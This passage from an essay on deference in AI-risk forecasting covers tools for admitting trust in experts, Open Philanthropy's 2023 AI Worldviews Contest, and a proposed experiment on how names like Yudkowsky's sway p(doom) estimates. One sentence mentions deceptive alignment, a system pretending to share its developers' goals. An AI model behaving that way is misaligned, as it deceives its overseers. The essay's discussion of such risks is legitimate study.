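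He also recommends naming the source of particular claims, so that listeners can discard them if the source turns out to be wrong. For example, if someone's 60% estimate depends on Yudkowsky's expectation of a sudden takeoff, a listener who doubts that expectation can adjust for it only if told that the estimate depends on it.

Another tool lets people admit that they took a claim on trust. In some communities, a person whose claim meets an objection is expected to defend it or give it up. Someone who took the claim on trust can't defend it, so she is tempted to bluff. TsviBT would let her say instead that she hasn't studied the matter, that she trusts Carol, who has answered her critics so far, and that anyone who wants to change her mind should show that Carol is wrong. Carol would then have a stronger duty to debate. On AI risk, Carol would often be Yudkowsky, who couldn't answer every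 critic his readers sent him. The reader would also have to judge whether he had won, which is difficult for the same reason that she deferred to him.

A newcomer who trusts Yudkowsky might find it easier to say in advance what would make her stop trusting him. TsviBT's examples of reasons to stop trusting an expert are visible errors that matter to the expert's case, a history of plausible arguments that turned out to be wrong, and fake credentials. She could decide what record of overconfident forecasts would change her mind, and then read Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's. Without such a condition, evidence about AI or Yudkowsky is unlikely to change her view.

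TsviBT also lists signs that you may be deferring without realising it: you associate the idea with a particular person, you feel nervous about saying the opposite, or you can't recall the arguments behind the arguments. He doesn't regard any of these as proof.

The most serious objection comes from a commenter whom TsviBT had mentored and advised not to defer. The commenter had noticed their own deference and didn't endorse it, but deferred anyway because social pressure, grantmaking and selection all encouraged it. They said that people who openly disagree must be ready to explain their whole argument from scratch to anyone who asks, while people who follow the consensus face a much lower standard. Someone replied that this was a bad situation and that it makes many of the tools ineffective, at least when only one person uses them.

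Admitting deference has a similar drawback. If only some people admit to it, listeners will discount their estimates and give full weight to those of people who pretend to have judged independently. TsviBT hopes to change this by making open deference respectable, though less so than original work, and treating pretence as the worst option. But pretence is hard to detect, particularly when people have convinced themselves that their views are their own. TsviBT, who has mentored many newcomers, says he never worked out how to make them see that they were collecting a consensus to defer to when they asked established experts what mattered.

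### Choosing whom to follow

Someone who works outside AI has no time to build her own forecast, and few people think she should. But she can't get an estimate just by trusting the experts, because she first has to decide who they are. If she chooses superforecasters, she is assuming that accuracy on short-term questions carries over to unprecedented ones. If she chooses the heads of AI companies, she is assuming that their inside knowledge matters more than their financial interest. If she chooses ordinary machine learning researchers, she is trusting the technical skill of people who mostly haven't thought about the question for long. Picking an expert at random doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide who is on the list.

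Her choice of expert may therefore affect her estimate more than anything she reads afterwards, and that choice is her own judgement even if she thinks she has none. That is a reason to extend Clarke's rule by also saying why you trust the person you follow. "I follow Yudkowsky because he has thought about this longest" and "I follow him because my friends do" would mean very different things to a listener.

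People also lose information when they copy a single number. Daniel Kokotajlo is known for expecting transformative AI soon. According to figures in *Broad Timelines*, his forecast implies a 28% chance that it arrives during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later still. Somebody who remembers only an early date ends up with a much more confident belief than his. One participant in the discussion suggested that forecasters give the dates by which they think the chance will have reached 25%, 50% and 75%. Another thought this would confuse more than nine in ten of the people he knows.

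Sometimes a non-specialist doesn't need an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. TsviBT advises people to argue from claims they can judge for themselves, when those claims are enough. A voter who would want independent safety tests whether the risk was 2% or 60% can support them without deciding between Yudkowsky and the superforecasters, and she could cite the attack on Hugging Face as a reason. A funder dividing money between AI and pandemics does need an estimate, because the best division depends on the probability.

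### Paying for arguments

In March 2023, Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 to people who could change its mind, in six prizes of between $25,000 and $50,000 (Schukraft and Favaloro 2023, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Entrants could address the probability that AGI would arrive by 1 January 2043, or the probability that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe through losing control of it.

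The judges were all Open Philanthropy employees. Two-thirds of the score depended on whether an essay raised considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and one-third on whether it clarified the concepts. The organisers kept the judges' names secret so that entrants wouldn't tailor their essays to one person's opinions. They also published the judges' starting estimates, which ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and about 5% to 50% on the second.

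This design was promising because an essay could win money by giving a new reason but not by citing an eminent supporter. The contest drew 135 entries, and Schukraft (2023) named the six winners that September in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The two first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets don't expect transformative AI within thirty years and to Quintin Pope's argument that human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead. Other winning essays put a default chance of below 1% on deceptive alignment, in which a system only pretends to share its developers' goals, and argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe. Open Philanthropy separately gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its 2022 tournament, calling it the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's own views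 on AI.

A reader asked how far Open Philanthropy had changed its mind. Schukraft answered that the organisation had no single view, and that he wouldn't interpret the winning entries as having moved the judges "a ton". When another reader asked whether any essay had changed any judge's estimate, nobody from the organisation replied in the thread. The organisers had published the judges' estimates before the contest but gave no new ones when they announced the winners. If each judge had published a probability before and after reading each essay, outsiders could have seen which arguments changed the judges' estimates and by how much.

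Schukraft didn't find it surprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, since the contest was meant to reward the best challenges to the judges' views. But an essay arguing for a 95% chance of catastrophe would also have challenged a panel whose highest estimate was 50%. So his explanation doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky's complaint that the prizes had predictably gone to arguments for later dates and lower risk. Perhaps nobody submitted a good essay arguing for earlier dates or higher risk, but someone would have to read the losing entries to find out.

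In a comment on the launch announcement, the philosopher David Thorstad asked for outside judges, because self-selecting groups tend to reinforce their own opinions. Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink and admitted that the staff might miss an excellent point from someone with an unfamiliar style, but he kept the panel internal because the aim was to inform the staff's thinking. Both were partly right. Outsiders would have been better judges of whether an argument was good, but only the staff could report whether it had changed their minds.

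A contest can also create new authorities. Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter who thought some of the winning essays were weak, worried that people would defer to Open Philanthropy's taste and put those essays on reading lists. The announcement said the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning essays, but it didn't specify which ones they found convincing. Anyone who trusted the prizes would have been adopting the judges' view without knowing their reasons.

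### An experiment with and without names

An experiment could measure how much of a newcomer's fear comes from the arguments and how much from the person making them, which none of these practices would do. In a comment on Clarke's post, aaron_mai proposed asking people for a probability, showing them the estimate of an expert or a layperson, and asking again. To test Garfinkel's charge, researchers would also have to give people arguments to read and vary whether they knew who made them.

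Experiments on peer review can test how much a famous name affects judgement. *Pandora's Box* describes one by a group at the University of Innsbruck, who asked 3,300 researchers to review an economics paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and his little-known former student Sabiou Inoua. Of those who saw only Smith's name, 38.5% agreed to review it, compared with 30.7% of those who saw no name and 28.5% of those who saw only Inoua's. The group then randomly assigned one of the three versions to people who had agreed without seeing a name. This separated the name's effect on who agreed to review the paper from its effect on what they thought of it. Reviewers rated the version with Smith's name highest.

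The other model is a computer science conference that hid authors' names until reviewers had submitted their first assessments, then revealed the names and let reviewers revise. *The role of author identities in peer review* (Shah, 2023) reports that reviewers changed the overall score in only 7.1% of reviews. Names may matter less to people who have already committed to a judgement, but these reviewers were also specialists, who had less need of names to guide them than a newcomer to AI risk would.

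For AI risk, the experimenters could write a short case for worry from premises that both Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano accept, and ask both men to approve it. They would then recruit people who knew little about the subject, ask for their p(doom) with a fixed event and deadline, and randomly give each of them one of seven versions:

- the arguments alone
- the arguments with Yudkowsky's name and a short biography
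- the arguments with his estimate but no name
- the arguments with both his name and his estimate
- three more versions with Christiano's name, his estimate, or both

Both men would have approved the text, so the experimenters could truthfully put either name on it. Everyone would give a second estimate after reading it and a third a month later, to see whether the effect lasted. People who had read the arguments alone would then learn whose they were and what he believed, and give a final estimate. Their first estimate after reading would be their independent impression, and their final one would be their all-things-considered view.

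The experimenters should compare how far people move as a share of the gap between their starting estimate and the one they saw. Suppose readers start at 10% and trust Yudkowsky and Christiano equally, so that they move 30% of the way towards whichever figure they see. If Yudkowsky's figure is 95%, they will rise to 35.5%, and if Christiano's is 22%, they will rise to 13.6%. Readers who saw Yudkowsky's figure would move about seven times as many points, only because it is further from where they started.

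| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Estimates rise by about the same amount in all seven versions | The reply that the arguments do the persuading |
| Estimates hardly rise with the arguments alone, but rise a lot with Yudkowsky's name and figure | Garfinkel's charge that his authority raises estimates |
| Readers move the same share of the way towards either man's figure | People defer, but Yudkowsky has no special hold on them |
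| Readers move a larger share of the way towards Yudkowsky's figure | His reputation gives him extra influence |
| Readers end up lower with Christiano's figure than with the arguments alone | Yudkowsky's complaint that respected moderates make people too calm |

The experiment would need about 390 readers per version, or roughly 2,700 in total for the seven versions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. This assumes that final estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Adjusting for each reader's first answer would reduce the number needed. With 22 readers per version, as in Field's survey, the experiment would probably detect only differences of about 21 points or more.

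Even a result that favoured the arguments would not address Sempere's worry that people hear a skewed sample of them, because every version would contain the same arguments. An eighth version that added the strongest objections would show how much the skew mattered.

The choice of participants matters most. Strangers recruited online have no reason to admire Yudkowsky and no friends who do, so a small effect among them would be weak evidence about LessWrong. People who have just applied to an introductory course on AI safety would be better subjects, and the organisers could ask for their estimates at the start and again each year. That would be too late for people who already put the risk at 80%, so the best evidence for them is whatever they wrote down before they knew what the people around them believed.
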